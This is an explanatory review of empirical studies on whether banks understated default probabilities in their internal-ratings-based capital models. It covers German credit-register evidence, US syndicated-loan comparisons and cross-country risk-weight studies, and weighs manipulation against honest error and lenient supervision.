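Behn and colleagues also compared risk weights, which take account of collateral and other loan terms, and found them 5 to 7 percentage points lower for IRB loans to the same firm. Initial write-offs on the IRB loans were slightly higher, by about 0.1% of the loan amount, though not significantly so with the bank-and-year effect included. Better protection against losses therefore does not explain the IRB loans' lower risk weights.

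### €34.7 billion of missing capital

To calculate how much capital the low estimates saved, Behn and colleagues sorted the IRB loans by reported PD into four groups with equal numbers of loans. They then recalculated the capital requirement for the unsecured part of the loans, using each group's actual default rate instead of its average PD.

| Reported PD | Defaults as a multiple of the estimate | Capital per 100 lent, using reported PDs | Capital per 100 lent, using actual defaults | Shortfall (€ billion) |
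|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | almost 10 | 1.9 | 6.1 | 24.4 |
| 0.1 to 0.4% | 4.5 | 3.9 | 7.8 | 5.7 |
| 0.4 to 1.1% | 2.7 | 6.7 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| Over 1.1% | 1.2 | 13.5 | 14.3 | 1.2 |

The total shortfall was €34.7 billion, or 76% of the capital that the reported PDs required for these loans. Most of it came from the loans that looked safest. Banks had reported an average PD of 0.06% for that group, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted. On roughly 59,500 observations, that is about 315 defaults, compared with the 36 that the estimates implied. On Moody's credit rating scale, the reported PD corresponds to Aa3 and the actual default rate to Ba1, seven notches lower.

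The 76% figure is probably a poor measure of how much banks deliberately lowered their estimates. Across all IRB loans, defaults were about 1.5 times the average PD, and multiplying every PD by 1.5 would add only about a fifth to the requirement. The rest of the shortfall arises because the errors are concentrated among the lowest PDs, where the capital requirement rises fastest as PD increases. Honest mistakes would produce some of that concentration, because when borrowers are sorted by an imperfect estimate, the lowest group will contain unusually many whose estimates are too low by accident. If one borrower in ten in the safest-looking group really had a PD of 5% and the bank had rated the other nine correctly, the group's default rate would be about 0.55%, close to the actual rate. The banks were short of capital whatever the cause, but the shortfall alone is not enough to establish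 whether they understated risk on purpose.

Under the Basel rules, a PD should reflect a long-run average, so defaults should exceed it in bad years, and German corporate defaults peaked in early 2009. The recession cannot fully explain the excess, since the IRB default rate was still half a percentage point above the estimates in 2012. But five years that start in a financial crisis are a short record for judging a long-run average, and the backtests for 2017 to 2024 cover calmer years. This problem affects the same-firm comparison much less because both banks were estimating the same firm's risk in the same year.

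### Did the gap follow the incentive?

If banks deliberately understated PDs to save capital, the understatement should have been largest where it saved the most. Behn and colleagues check this with what they call the curvature test. The capital formula is steepest at low PDs, so a cut of a given number of percentage points saves the most capital there. In the same-firm sample, the gap between IRB and standardised PDs was about 30% for firms with PDs below the median and 12% for those above it. The gap was still larger for safer firms when they allowed for any general difference between a bank's transferred and waiting portfolios in a given year, so the order in which banks transferred their portfolios does not explain the pattern.

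But if banks cut their estimates by a fixed percentage, they gain more by understating the risk of weaker borrowers. A 22% cut saves 0.66 of capital per 100 lent when the true PD is 0.49%, and about 0.96 when it is 5%. The prediction behind the curvature test therefore depends on Behn and colleagues' assumption that what a bank stands to lose by being caught varies less across the range of PDs than what it gains. Their prediction has some support, because supervisors are much more likely to notice understatement among risky borrowers. Among 1,000 borrowers, reporting 0.38% instead of 0.49% leaves about one unexplained default a year, while reporting 3.9% instead of 5% leaves 11. Banks also understated risk less for the very few firms with an outside agency's rating, which supervisors could compare with the bank's figure.

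A more direct test uses banks' capital ratios. It covers only IRB loans and compares banks that lent to the same firm in the same year. For each extra percentage point in a bank's capital ratio, the PD it reported was about 2% higher. A bank with a ratio of 10% would therefore report a PD about 11% lower than a bank with a ratio of 16% would for the same firm.

Banks with capital ratios up to 9.9% understated default risk the most. At banks with ratios above 16.7%, the estimates were higher than the actual default rate. This is strong evidence that the recession alone doesn't explain the understatement, because the best-capitalised banks went through the same recession.

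The true relationship may be stronger than estimated, because understating PDs also raises a bank's measured capital ratio. But cautious managers might choose both high PDs and capital well above the minimum, which would produce the same relationship even if no bank were responding to the requirement. Because the test measures how close banks are to the regulatory minimum, it cannot show whether they wanted relief from the requirement or had owners with little at stake.

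Banks that relied more on lending reported lower PDs for the same firm than banks that earned more from fees, trading and other non-interest income. This also fits the motive, since a lower requirement on loans is worth more to a bank that mostly lends. The result for bank size is harder to interpret. A bank twice as large reported PDs about 2% higher, although one might expect large banks to be the most skilled at lowering their requirements. The paper made no firm prediction about size, and it suggests that large banks may have found it easier to adjust other figures, such as loss given default (LGD) or those from their trading-risk models.

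Accounting rules have since affected banks' internal ratings too. The accounting standard IFRS 9 requires banks to set money aside for expected losses, and the amount jumps when a borrower's internal rating falls below investment grade. Using later German loan data, Bischof, Haselmann and colleagues (2022), in *Limitations of Implementing an Expected Credit Loss Model*, found that banks facing the new rules assigned better internal ratings to the same borrowers.

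### New loans and old loans

A bank could save capital by lowering the PDs of its existing borrowers as soon as a portfolio moved to the IRB approach. Behn and colleagues followed lending relationships from the standardised approach into the IRB approach and found no significant change in the PD. Their estimates are precise enough to rule out anything close to a 22% fall. Supervisors could easily have spotted a sudden drop across a whole portfolio.

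The gap came from new lending. The paper's cohort test compared IRB loans granted in 2006, before the reform, with those granted in 2007, after it, to see how well their PDs matched later defaults. In 2009 the PDs on the 2007 loans understated actual defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more than the PDs on the 2006 loans did. In 2010 the difference was about 1 point.

If the deterioration came from more careless lending in 2007, at the end of a boom, standardised loans from that year should show it too. There was no significant difference between the two years' standardised loans. The 2009 estimates are too imprecise to rule out an equally large effect, but the 2010 estimates do rule it out.

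The split between the two years is also imprecise. Deutsche Bundesbank's *Approval for banks to use Internal Ratings Based (IRB) approaches* (2005) gave 2008 as the start of the advanced version, and *The Basel Framework in practice* (2009), also from the Bundesbank, says Basel II applied to all German institutions from January 2008. For some loans from 2007, PDs therefore did not yet affect capital, which would probably make the measured difference smaller.

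Banks could not change an approved model without the supervisor's permission, but some inputs call for judgement, such as the quality of a firm's management or its competitive position. Behn and colleagues suggest that the new rules gave bank staff less reason to record bad news of this kind, so models calibrated on candid inputs produced PDs that were too low for new loans. They compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and say explicitly that they are not alleging fraud.

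In the comparison of relationships before and after transfer, a loan counted as IRB only after the bank had lent the firm more and reassessed it. This fits the explanation above poorly, because if staff left out bad news whenever they made a new assessment, these PDs should have fallen too. Perhaps banks were more careful with firms whose earlier PDs were already on file than with new customers, or perhaps the new customers were different.

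### Winner's curse

Banks could have recorded low PDs on new loans without deliberately understating any estimate. Suppose five banks assess a firm whose true PD is 0.5%, and their honest estimates are 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7%. The bank with the 0.3% estimate offers the best terms and makes the loan. Only its estimate enters the credit register, so the recorded PD is too low even though the five estimates are right on average. Economists call this the winner's curse. The IRB approach strengthens the effect, because a low estimate now reduces the bank's capital requirement as well as its expected loss.

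Lending shifted as the winner's curse predicts. Banks that adopted the IRB approach increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks after the reform, and they expanded most to firms with low PDs. Within the adopting banks, loans in portfolios already transferred to IRB grew about 8% more than loans in portfolios still awaiting transfer. The winner's curse also explains why the errors were in new loans while the PDs of existing customers did not change. It could account for some of the pattern in bank capital too, since a bank short of capital has the most reason to pursue customers that its own model rates as safe.

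But an honest bank should notice the problem after a while, because its new customers would default more often than predicted, and the yearly validation should have led it to correct its models. Yet the understatement lasted through all five years. Behn and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out unconscious errors of this kind, but they use interest rates to argue that the winner's curse is not the main explanation.

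### What the interest rates suggest

If a bank won a customer because it was honestly optimistic about the customer's risk, it should be charging that customer a low rate. The register does not contain interest rates, so the researchers inferred them by working out repayment schedules from quarterly loan balances and matching these with the interest payments in firms' accounts. This gave rates for 11,759 observations, but only 1,677 could be used to compare loans to the same firm. The inferred rates closely matched the actual rates in a small sample where those were known.

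Banks charged an average of 8.8% on IRB loans and 7.9% on standardised loans. For the same firm in the same year, the IRB loan cost about 1 percentage point more, or 2 points after controlling for the bank-and-year effect. The banks that made the IRB loans charged the borrower more even though they had reported it as safer than other lenders did. Behn and colleagues conclude that the banks knew about the risk.

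The direction of the interest-rate gap counts against sincere optimism, but understated PDs can explain only a small part of its size. Reporting a PD of 0.38% instead of 0.49% hides an expected loss worth only about 0.05 percentage points of interest a year, and the measured gap is 20 to 40 times that. Most of it must reflect something else, such as longer maturities, the bank's bargaining power or errors in the inferred rates, which have a standard deviation of almost 6 percentage points. The estimates control for loan size, collateral and whether the bank was the firm's main lender, but not for maturity. The rates are therefore some evidence that banks did not believe their own low PDs, but almost no evidence of what they thought the true PDs were.

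Behn and colleagues think it unlikely that the higher interest rates were compensation for recession risk, which a PD does not measure. Loans that tend to default together in bad times should default less often in good times than other loans with the same average PD. But the IRB loans defaulted more often than the standardised loans in both the downturn and the recovery.

If banks did price loans on one assessment of risk and report another, the use test had failed in its main purpose. Supervisors could not easily detect this because they did not see the interest rates on individual loans. The extra interest did not necessarily make the banks safer, since during these years the IRB banks paid out 40% of their profits to shareholders, while the other German banks as a group kept all their earnings and raised new capital.

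### Did banks transfer their most optimistic models first?

The same-firm gap could also arise if each bank had some models that were too optimistic and some that were too cautious, and introduced the optimistic ones first. *The rollout of internal credit risk models* (Schlam and Woyand, 2023) gives some reason to suspect this. It tracks the share of loans under the IRB approach at 386 large banks from 2007 to 2016 and finds that the first steps of the move to IRB brought the largest reductions in risk-weighted assets, so banks appear to have started where the savings were greatest.

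A portfolio can bring a large saving because its borrowers really are safe. That would be harmless, and it could not explain why two banks report different default probabilities for the same firm. Selection could explain the difference only if banks had transferred optimistic models early, which the German approval process made difficult because supervisors held back models that performed badly. Such selection would also have affected old and new loans alike, but Behn and colleagues found the extra error in the new ones.

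The researchers take a subtler explanation more seriously. A bank could favour a model that sets PDs too low for safe borrowers and too high for risky ones. The average PD would still match the average default rate, so the model would pass a test on the whole portfolio, but the bank would need less capital because the capital formula is steepest for safe borrowers. Some banks may have done this, but it cannot explain everything, since the IRB estimates were too low on average and defaults exceeded the estimates even in the riskiest group.

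Schlam and Woyand also found tentative evidence that banks' predictions of credit risk became more accurate as the transfer went on. Regulators had hoped for this improvement, and it is compatible with the German results if models became better at ranking borrowers while their estimates stayed too low overall.

### Rigid rules

Supervisors discouraged frequent departures from an approved model. Perhaps loan officers saw the recession coming and raised interest rates at once, but could not change the PDs. This would explain why interest rates tracked risk better than PDs did, even if the banks had no intention of saving capital.

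Estimates that respond slowly should be too low going into a recession and too high coming out. The PDs on IRB loans rose from 1.53% in 2008 to 1.99% in 2010 and fell again by 2012, but they stayed below actual default rates throughout. Slow adjustment also would not make the PDs depend on the lender's capital ratio.

Behn and colleagues tested whether rigidity was the problem by comparing the two versions of the IRB approach. If it was, the advanced version, which leaves more of the estimates to the bank, should have done better. Instead, its loans had lower risk weights but higher losses and higher interest rates. The understatement of PDs was greater in the advanced version in 2008 but greater in the simpler one from 2010 to 2012. Banks with more figures to choose from may have had less need to adjust the PD. Most of these differences were not statistically significant in the strictest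 regressions, so the comparison is weak evidence against rigidity, and the pattern by bank capital is stronger evidence.

### Why supervisors did not stop it

Supervisors may have missed the understatement. They examined hundreds of models one at a time, while the study pooled nearly 240,000 observations of IRB loans. A single portfolio contains few defaults, and the errors were largest among borrowers who rarely default. The new loans that accounted for most of the understatement had no earlier estimates of default probability to compare with.

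Supervisors may also have been lenient with the largest banks, and there is now more evidence of this. In November 2014 the European Central Bank took over direct supervision of large euro-area banks, while smaller ones stayed with national supervisors. In *Supranational Supervision*, Haselmann, Singla and Vig (2022) followed 43 German banks that used the IRB approach, of which 29 moved to the ECB and 14 stayed with national supervisors. After the change, the banks that moved raised their risk weights by about 7 percentage points relative to the others for loans to the same firm, and their estimated probabilities of default by 4.1%. Their losses did not change, which suggests that the increases came from a change in supervisory standards rather than from riskier loans.

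Before the change, larger banks reported risk weights 8.2 points lower than smaller banks did for the same firm, even though the larger banks lost more on those loans. Afterwards the difference disappeared. Haselmann and colleagues interpret the pattern as preferential treatment of large banks. They found no similar favour for banks with heavy losses, so national supervisors do not seem to have been protecting troubled lenders.

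This is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that larger banks reported slightly higher PDs. LGD may explain part of the difference, because risk weights also depend on it and banks on the advanced version estimate it themselves. But the later study finds that PDs, too, became equal only after the ECB took over, so the two results on bank size still partly conflict. The 4.1% rise in PDs is also small compared with a gap of 22 to 29%. If the gap was still that wide when the ECB took over, stricter supervision of the large banks corrected some of the understatement, but probably not most of it.

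The remaining possibility is that supervisors knew about the understatement and allowed it, to encourage banks to adopt the new approach and keep lending. Regulators had openly built in a small discount for adopters. In the German data, the standardised loans had an average risk weight of 61.6%, while the IRB formula would have given them 59%. The understatement of PDs went well beyond that discount. Behn and colleagues argue that the officials were surprised, citing speeches from 2013 and 2014 in which central bankers complained about inconsistent risk weights, and later reforms that limited how far banks' own estimates could lower their capital. The speeches and reforms came several years after the first portfolios moved, so they are weak evidence of what supervisors knew in 2008. If supervisors were tolerating low estimates then, banks had no penalty to fear, and even a bank well placed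 to know its borrowers had little incentive to report what it knew.

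## Several banks rating the same borrower

The German study compared estimates made under two sets of rules, while syndicated loans let researchers compare banks with more capital to banks with less. One bank, the agent, arranges such a loan and usually sets the interest rate, and other banks take shares in it. All the members lend to the same company under the same contract, and each earns interest and bears losses in proportion to its share. If one member reports a lower probability of default (PD) than the others on loan after loan, the cause must be something about the bank, such as its model or the loans it chooses to join.

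Plosser and Santos (2018) made this comparison with American data in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* and found that banks with less capital reported lower risk estimates.

### Low capital and low estimates

American regulators collect data on large syndicated loans through the Shared National Credit Program. Each quarter from 2009, banks adopting Basel II had to report the PD and loss given default (LGD) they assigned to each loan. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014), an earlier draft of the same study, used reports from fifteen very large banks on 14,870 loans to 7,569 borrowers. The data run from 2010 to September 2013.

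For each loan and quarter, they took the median PD among the reporting members and measured how far each bank's PD was from it. If three banks report 0.4%, 0.5% and 0.9%, the deviations are −0.1, 0 and +0.4 percentage points. If only two banks report, the median is halfway between their PDs, so each deviation is half the gap between the two banks. Across all its loans, the most optimistic bank's PDs averaged 25% below the median, and the most pessimistic bank's averaged 69% above.

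The main measure of capital was the Tier 1 ratio, core capital divided by risk-weighted assets (RWA), which averaged 13.3%. For each percentage point lower a bank's ratio was, its PDs were about 0.07 percentage points lower relative to the rest of the syndicate. That is roughly 3% of the average PD of 2.5%, close to the 2% per point in the German same-firm comparison.

A second measure, the Tier 1 gap, gave nearly the same result. It is the difference between a bank's actual Tier 1 ratio and the ratio expected from its size, profitability, leverage and nationality at that date. Because the expected ratio accounts for leverage, the gap mostly reflects how close a bank is to its regulatory minimum, not how much its owners have at stake relative to its assets. Closeness to the minimum therefore seems to be the kind of weak capital that matters here, which suggests that banks wanted relief from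 the requirement.

If so, the link should be stronger on loans where a low PD saves more capital or is easier to defend. The table shows how many percentage points the reported PD falls when the Tier 1 gap is one point lower.

| Type of loan | Fall in PD | Comparison group | Fall in PD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest third | 0.15 | Other loans | 0.02 |
| Borrower has drawn money | 0.08 | Nothing drawn | 0.02 |
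| Largest third of the bank's own loans | 0.09 | Other loans | 0.05 |
| Private company | 0.08 | Public company | 0.04 |

The first row doesn't necessarily contradict the German data, in which the gap was widest for the safest firms, because the German gap was a percentage of the PD and the table is in percentage points. Half of the American loans had PDs below 0.7%, so the riskiest third must have averaged about 6% to bring the overall average to 2.5%. A fall of 0.15 points is 2 or 3% of that PD, and a fall of 0.02 points is a similar fraction of the PD on a safer loan. Banks may have lowered all their estimates by about the same proportion.

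The other rows are better evidence of a motive. Banks have more discretion in rating private companies, because these usually have no agency rating and publish less information. The result for large loans hardly changed when Plosser and Santos also controlled for the bank's share of the syndicate, which is evidence against the explanation that banks took big shares in loans they were sincerely optimistic about.

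### How much capital a low estimate saves

Versions of the study give different figures for the effect on capital. The 2014 draft's abstract says that differences in PD of up to 1 percentage point can improve a typical loan portfolio's Tier 1 ratio by as much as 33%. Its introduction applies the 33% to RWA, and its conclusion gives 30%. Later slides by Plosser and Santos, also titled *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, put the possible reduction in RWA at up to 20%. The abstract of the 2018 article gives the direction of each result but no percentage.

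The capital formula suggests why the figures differ. For the draft's typical loan, with an LGD of 35% and a maturity of three years, cutting the PD from 1.5% to 0.5% lowers RWA by 33%. Cutting it from 1.5% to 0.8%, an example the draft also uses, lowers RWA by 19%. The larger figure seems to come from assuming a bigger gap between banks' PDs, not a stronger link between PDs and capital.

Both figures describe extremes. A more ordinary comparison is between a bank whose Tier 1 ratio is one standard deviation below average, at 10.9%, and a bank one standard deviation above, at 15.7%. The estimated link implies that the less-capitalised bank's PDs for the same borrowers are about 0.36 percentage points lower. If the better-capitalised bank reports a PD of 1.5%, the other reports 1.14% and needs about 8% less capital for the loan.

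### Other reasons for the link

Some banks may have a greater appetite for risk, and therefore both hold less capital and judge borrowers to be safer. To test this, Plosser and Santos added bank fixed effects, which compare each bank with itself at other times. The link between capital and PDs shrank by about 40% but remained. When a bank's Tier 1 ratio was a point lower than usual, its PDs were about 0.05 points lower relative to those of other banks. Lasting differences in appetite for risk could therefore explain only part of the link.

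Reverse causation would produce the opposite pattern, since low PDs reduce RWA and so raise the Tier 1 ratio. Poor modelling is also unlikely to explain the low PDs, because it should make some PDs too high and others too low.

Selection is harder to rule out. A bank short of capital might join only the syndicates for which it estimates a low PD. Banks that took part in fewer loans did report lower PDs, but the link between capital and PDs was unchanged after allowing for this. The link was also stronger among agent banks just after they had arranged a loan. Plosser and Santos argue that agents are less likely to choose loans for their low PDs, since they also earn fees and want to keep the borrower as a customer. This is not conclusive, because banks compete to become the agent, and the bank with the lowest PD estimate can offer the best terms.

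The study has about 150,000 observations, but they come from only fifteen banks, so its evidence about bank capital is thinner than a sample that size would usually provide. Leaving out any one bank did not change the main results.

### What loan prices add

A bank that reports less risk than it privately expects should charge interest rates that look high for the probabilities of default (PDs) it reports. If it also leaves some of what it knows out of the PDs, differences in PDs should be a poor explanation for why it charges some borrowers more than others.

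To check both predictions, Plosser and Santos matched the PDs with interest rates on 4,683 new loans, using only agent banks. For each bank, they estimated how much the interest margin rose with the PD, and what share of the variation in margins the PD and other loan features explained. Banks with less capital charged more per unit of reported risk. The explained share was about 3 percentage points lower for each point by which the Tier 1 gap was lower.

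Only eight banks had enough loans for this test. The explained share ranged from 36% to 67%, but the two highest figures came from banks with 61 and 82 loans, and an equation with many variables can fit so few loans well by chance. Plosser and Santos therefore repeated the test on ten groups of similar size, sorted by the bank's capital. The link between capital and the explained share remained significant, but only at the 10% level, and three of the four estimates for the price of risk were no longer significant.

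The 2018 abstract still reports that weakly capitalised banks' estimates explain loan prices less well. This could reflect deliberate understatement, but it could also reflect a bank that has a poor model and prices loans by other means. The low PDs themselves are stronger evidence of a motive.

### Larger disagreements about losses

Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found fewer systematic differences in PDs. They used a May 2011 Federal Reserve survey of nine large American banks, which covered 659 syndicated loans held by at least two of them. The median PD was 0.36%. Half of the pairs of estimates for the same loan were within 0.17 percentage points of each other, but more than a tenth were over 1 point apart.

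Yet most banks were not consistently high or low. Firestone and Rezende used the median bank as the benchmark, and only three of the other eight differed significantly from it in their average PD. In proportional terms, six of the eight were within about 9% of the benchmark, while the lowest was about 22% below it and the highest 35% above. Only the highest differed significantly on this measure.

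Firestone and Rezende's results conflict less with Plosser and Santos's than they first appear to. Firestone and Rezende did not test whether PDs varied with banks' capital, and a single survey of nine banks would have been too small for a good test. Fewer than 2% of the loans in their sample went to private companies, for which Plosser and Santos found a stronger link between PDs and capital. Plosser and Santos's fifteen banks also included foreign ones, which supplied about 60% of the study's quarterly bank observations.

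Banks disagreed more consistently about LGD. Seven of the eight differed significantly from the middle bank, with one 12.8 percentage points lower and another 17.4 higher. If the middle bank assigned a loan the median LGD of 40.7%, those two would assign it 27.9% and 58.1%. The capital required by the formula is proportional to LGD, so the second bank would need about twice as much capital as the first for an identical loan.

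Firestone and Rezende give several innocent reasons for this. Banks see many loans that might default but few that do, so they have much less data on losses. Rating agencies publish default rates that banks can use to check their PDs, but until recently offered little on recoveries. Banks also differ in how early they classify loans as troubled. A bank that does so early will record more cases in which it eventually loses nothing, which lowers its average LGD. Differences in skill at collecting debts should matter less within a syndicate, because the members share what they recover.

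Banks with low LGDs were no more likely than others to have low PDs, though one might expect them to be if they were trying to reduce both. They did hold larger shares of loans to which they assigned low LGDs. This could mean that they believed their estimates, or that they preferred loans that needed less capital.

In the fifteen-bank data, Plosser and Santos found no significant link between LGD and the Tier 1 ratio, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect on required capital as large as that of the PDs. When they multiplied PD by LGD to get the expected loss, weakly capitalised banks still reported significantly less risk, so higher LGDs did not cancel out their lower PDs.

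### Noise and bias

Two banks can disagree about a borrower because of noise or bias. Noise varies from one borrower to the next, so a bank that is too optimistic about one company is too pessimistic about another, and over a large portfolio most of the errors cancel. Bias pushes a bank's estimates in the same direction for all its borrowers, so those errors do not cancel.

Berg and Koziol (2017), in *An analysis of the consistency of banks' internal ratings*, used the German credit register to compare default probabilities estimated by 40 banks for 17,000 companies between 2008 and 2012. Estimates for the same borrower varied widely. Fixed differences between banks explained only 5% of this variation, and the other 95% was specific to each pairing of bank and borrower.

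But a small share of the variation in single loans can be most of the variation in whole portfolios. Suppose a bank has n loans of equal size and its errors on different borrowers are independent. Averaging divides the variance of the noise by n but leaves the bias unchanged, so the share of the remaining variance that comes from bias is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95/n).

The share is 5% with one loan, 50% with 19 loans and 98% with 1,000 loans. The American data show a similar pattern. The bank making the estimate and the date together explained about 5% of the variation in PD deviations on single loans. The Tier 1 gap and the date explained about a third of the variation across whole portfolios.

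The size of the bias therefore matters more than its share of the disagreement. Berg and Koziol recalculated the capital ratios of the ten largest banks in their sample, replacing the risk weights based on each bank's own PDs with the average across all banks. No ratio changed by more than 10%, or about 1 percentage point. A change that large would matter to a bank near its minimum ratio, but it is far smaller than the disagreement about single borrowers would suggest.

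The 10% limit also looks small beside the 76% shortfall that Behn and colleagues calculated from the same register for the same years, but the two figures measure different things. Berg and Koziol compared each bank with the average bank, so an error that all the banks shared would not affect their result. Behn and colleagues compared estimates with defaults, and much of the shortfall they found came from errors in the lowest PDs, which could be partly noise.

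Even random errors in PDs that average out to zero lower capital requirements somewhat, because required capital rises less steeply at higher PDs. Suppose every borrower has a true PD of 0.5%, but the bank reports 0.2% for half of them and 0.8% for the rest, so the average is correct. On the terms of the earlier example, the bank needs 3.72 of capital per 100 lent to the first group and 7.20 for the second, an average of 5.46. With accurate PDs, it would need 5.90, about 8% more.

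The disagreement persisted in later data. Stepankova (2020), in *Consistency of Banks' Internal Probability of Default Estimates*, concluded that a considerable part of the variance was systematic, especially in models for funds, and that the COVID-19 pandemic greatly increased the dispersion. A related article, *Consistency of banks' internal probability of default estimates* (2023), again found substantial variance in 4.9 million default-probability estimates from 28 global banks, covering January 2016 to June 2020.

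### Estimates that did not yet count

The American banks' estimates did not yet determine their capital requirements. All nine banks in the 2011 survey were in a "parallel run" or approaching one. During a parallel run, a bank calculates its Basel II requirement, but the older fixed weights still determine how much capital it must hold. According to Firestone and Rezende, no American bank had left the parallel run by October 2013. The data in the 2014 draft end a month earlier, so the banks in that draft whose regulators had already approved their models must have been foreign.

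A low PD could not raise the Tier 1 ratio of a bank in a parallel run, so reverse causation is not a problem for these banks. But a low PD also saved them no capital at the time. Plosser and Santos argue that they still had reason to choose models that would give low RWA after approval. Firestone and Rezende add that investors and regulators already used the Basel II figures to judge how risky a bank was.

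The later slides show no sign that the link between capital and PDs was stronger where the estimates were binding, as it should have been if immediate relief were the main motive. The link held separately among approved banks and among banks in a parallel run. With bank fixed effects, a Tier 1 ratio one point lower went with PDs about 0.08 points lower at American banks and 0.05 points lower at foreign ones. With the Tier 1 gap in place of the ratio, the figure was about 0.05 for both groups, although the American estimate was not significant.

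This weakens the case that banks were responding directly to the capital requirement. A bank preparing for approval has reason to favour optimistic models in general, but less reason to lower its PDs in the quarters when its capital is low. In the German data, PDs on loans awaiting approval were about right or too high. The American banks may have been looking further ahead, or some other change within the banks may have affected both their capital and their PDs.

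### Which bank is right

If one bank reports a PD of 0.38% and another reports 0.49%, the first may be understating the risk, the second may be overstating it, or both may be too low. The median is only a convenient benchmark, and if all the members of a syndicate understated PDs equally, every deviation from it would be zero. Plosser and Santos say that their result concerns differences between banks, not accuracy in predicting defaults. Their paper's title referred to the "quality" of risk models in 2014 and to "inconsistent" risk models in 2018, and the later wording fits the evidence better.

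Differences in caution could produce the same pattern. Firestone and Rezende suggest that some banks care less than others about the extra capital that cautious estimates require. A bank with plenty of capital can more easily accept a large margin of conservatism. The gap would then exist because strong banks overstate risk, and the weak banks' estimates might be accurate.

Only defaults can show which banks' estimates are accurate, and one bank has too few of them in a single year. The German study covered enough loans to compare estimates with defaults, and it found that estimates were too low at the banks with the least capital and too high at those with the most.

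A supervisor can still use comparisons between banks to decide which models to inspect first. But Plosser and Santos warn that once banks know about the comparison, they may report what they expect the other banks to report. Their estimates would then differ less even if they became no more accurate, and a bank that noticed a danger the others had missed would have a reason to leave it out of its estimated probabilities of default.

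## Average risk weights compared across banks and countries

Credit registers like Germany's are confidential, and each covers only one country. But large banks publish their total assets and risk-weighted assets (RWA), so anyone can divide RWA by total assets to get a bank's average risk weight, also called its risk density. Researchers have used this figure to compare banks in dozens of countries.

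But different events can lower a bank's density by the same amount. Suppose a bank has 50 in company loans with a risk weight of 65%, 40 in mortgages at 15% and 10 in cash at zero. Its density is 38.5%. If it moves 10 from company loans into cash, its density falls to 32%. If it instead keeps every loan but reports lower probabilities of default (PDs), which cut the weight on company loans from 65% to 52%, its density also falls to 32%. Readers can't tell from the published totals whether the bank became safer or only changed its estimates.

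### Four possible causes of a fall

Mariathasan and Merrouche (2013), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, followed 115 banks in 21 mostly rich countries from 2004 to 2010. Between 2007 and 2010, all of the banks won approval to use the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach. The basic equation compares each bank before and after approval, controlling for the year, the bank's size, its total lending and economic growth in its home country.

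After approval, density was 2.9 percentage points lower, a fall from 51.5% to 48.6% for the average bank. If the bank's actual capital stays the same, its capital ratio rises from 10.57% to 11.21%. Some fall was expected, since banks had lobbied for lower requirements and the Basel Committee had intended a small discount for adopters. The cause is disputed, and Mariathasan and Merrouche set out four possible causes, each with a prediction that the data could contradict.

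| Cause | How it lowers density | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Safer assets | The bank moves money into assets with low risk weights | The fall disappears after allowing for the mix of assets |
| Better measurement | The old fixed weights were too high for some loans, and the models correct them | The bank can hold less capital without becoming more fragile |
| Faulty models | The bank honestly relies on wrong assumptions | The bank also misjudges applicants, so bad loans increase; the strictness of supervision makes little difference |
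| Manipulation | The bank picks assumptions that lower its requirement | The fall is smaller under close supervision and larger at banks with little capital |

### How well the tests separate them

To test for a move to safer assets, Mariathasan and Merrouche replaced total lending with corporate loans, residential loans and liquid assets. Few banks published this breakdown, so the sample shrank from as many as 597 yearly observations to 148, and the average fall in risk weights after approval was no longer statistically significant. It became significant again when they dropped the controls for the year. This is weak evidence because all the banks switched within four years of one another, during a financial crisis. Without the year controls, the estimated effect of approval includes the effects of anything else that happened in those years, such as a general retreat to safer assets. The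 three categories are also too broad to show whether a bank stopped lending to weak companies and lent to strong ones instead. A move to safer assets could therefore explain a good part of the average fall.

Even in the small sample, banks with little capital reported significantly lower density after approval. Much of the case for manipulation depends on this result. Mariathasan and Merrouche measured capital against total assets, which reflects how much the owners had at stake, not how close the bank was to its regulatory minimum. They mainly counted a bank as "low capital" if it fell below the sample average plus one standard deviation, so the group probably included most of the banks. The result was similar when they divided the sample at the average.

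Density could also fall further at such banks without any understatement of risk. A mortgage lender can operate with little capital relative to its assets because its loans are safe, and Basel I gave home mortgages a weight of 50% however safe they were. An accurate model would therefore cut density most at such lenders. Controlling for the amount of residential lending does not rule out this explanation, because the weight on those loans changed when the model was approved, even if the amount stayed the same.

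The evidence against better measurement as the explanation comes from banks that failed between 2007 and 2010, meaning that they went bankrupt, had to merge, or were rescued or nationalised by governments. Density rose before failure at banks that had not yet adopted the IRB approach. It did not rise at banks that had, and it fell at adopters with little capital. The adopters' estimates were evidently missing something. But models fitted honestly to several good years would also have missed it, and a bank with sound loan models can still fail because it loses its funding or holds bad securities.

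If the models were faulty through honest error, banks should have relied on them and accepted worse borrowers. After approval, the share of impaired loans, which the bank no longer expects to collect in full, rose at well-capitalised banks but not at those with little capital. Mariathasan and Merrouche admit that banks with little capital may have been slower to classify loans as impaired. These banks also raised their dividends relative to assets after approval, while better-capitalised banks cut theirs. This suggests that banks with little capital were less prudent in general, but it is not evidence about the models themselves.

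Differences in supervision provide a better test of whether banks understated risk deliberately. Density fell less in countries with strict external auditing, measured by seven questions such as whether auditors must report misconduct to the supervisor. It fell more where one supervisor had many IRB banks to oversee. Mariathasan and Merrouche argue that honest errors would not follow this pattern, because a supervisor is unlikely to understand a bank's risks better than the bank does. That is probably too strong, since a supervisor who has seen dozens of models may well catch an honest mistake. The comparison also covers only 21 countries, which differ in many ways besides their audit rules.

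Two other results fit manipulation less well. Banks approved for the advanced version of the IRB approach, which leaves more of the estimates to them, showed no larger fall than the rest. Whether a bank had moved more than 80% of its portfolio to IRB also made no difference. This may be because the first steps of the move brought the largest reductions in RWA, as Schlam and Woyand found.

Mariathasan and Merrouche concede that they cannot rule out any of the four causes, but argue that only manipulation is compatible with all of their results. In the published version (2014), they attribute "part of the decline" to strategic modelling. That is plausible given the loan-level evidence from Germany, but their own data cannot show how large that part is.

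### Advanced models, home markets and lenient supervisors

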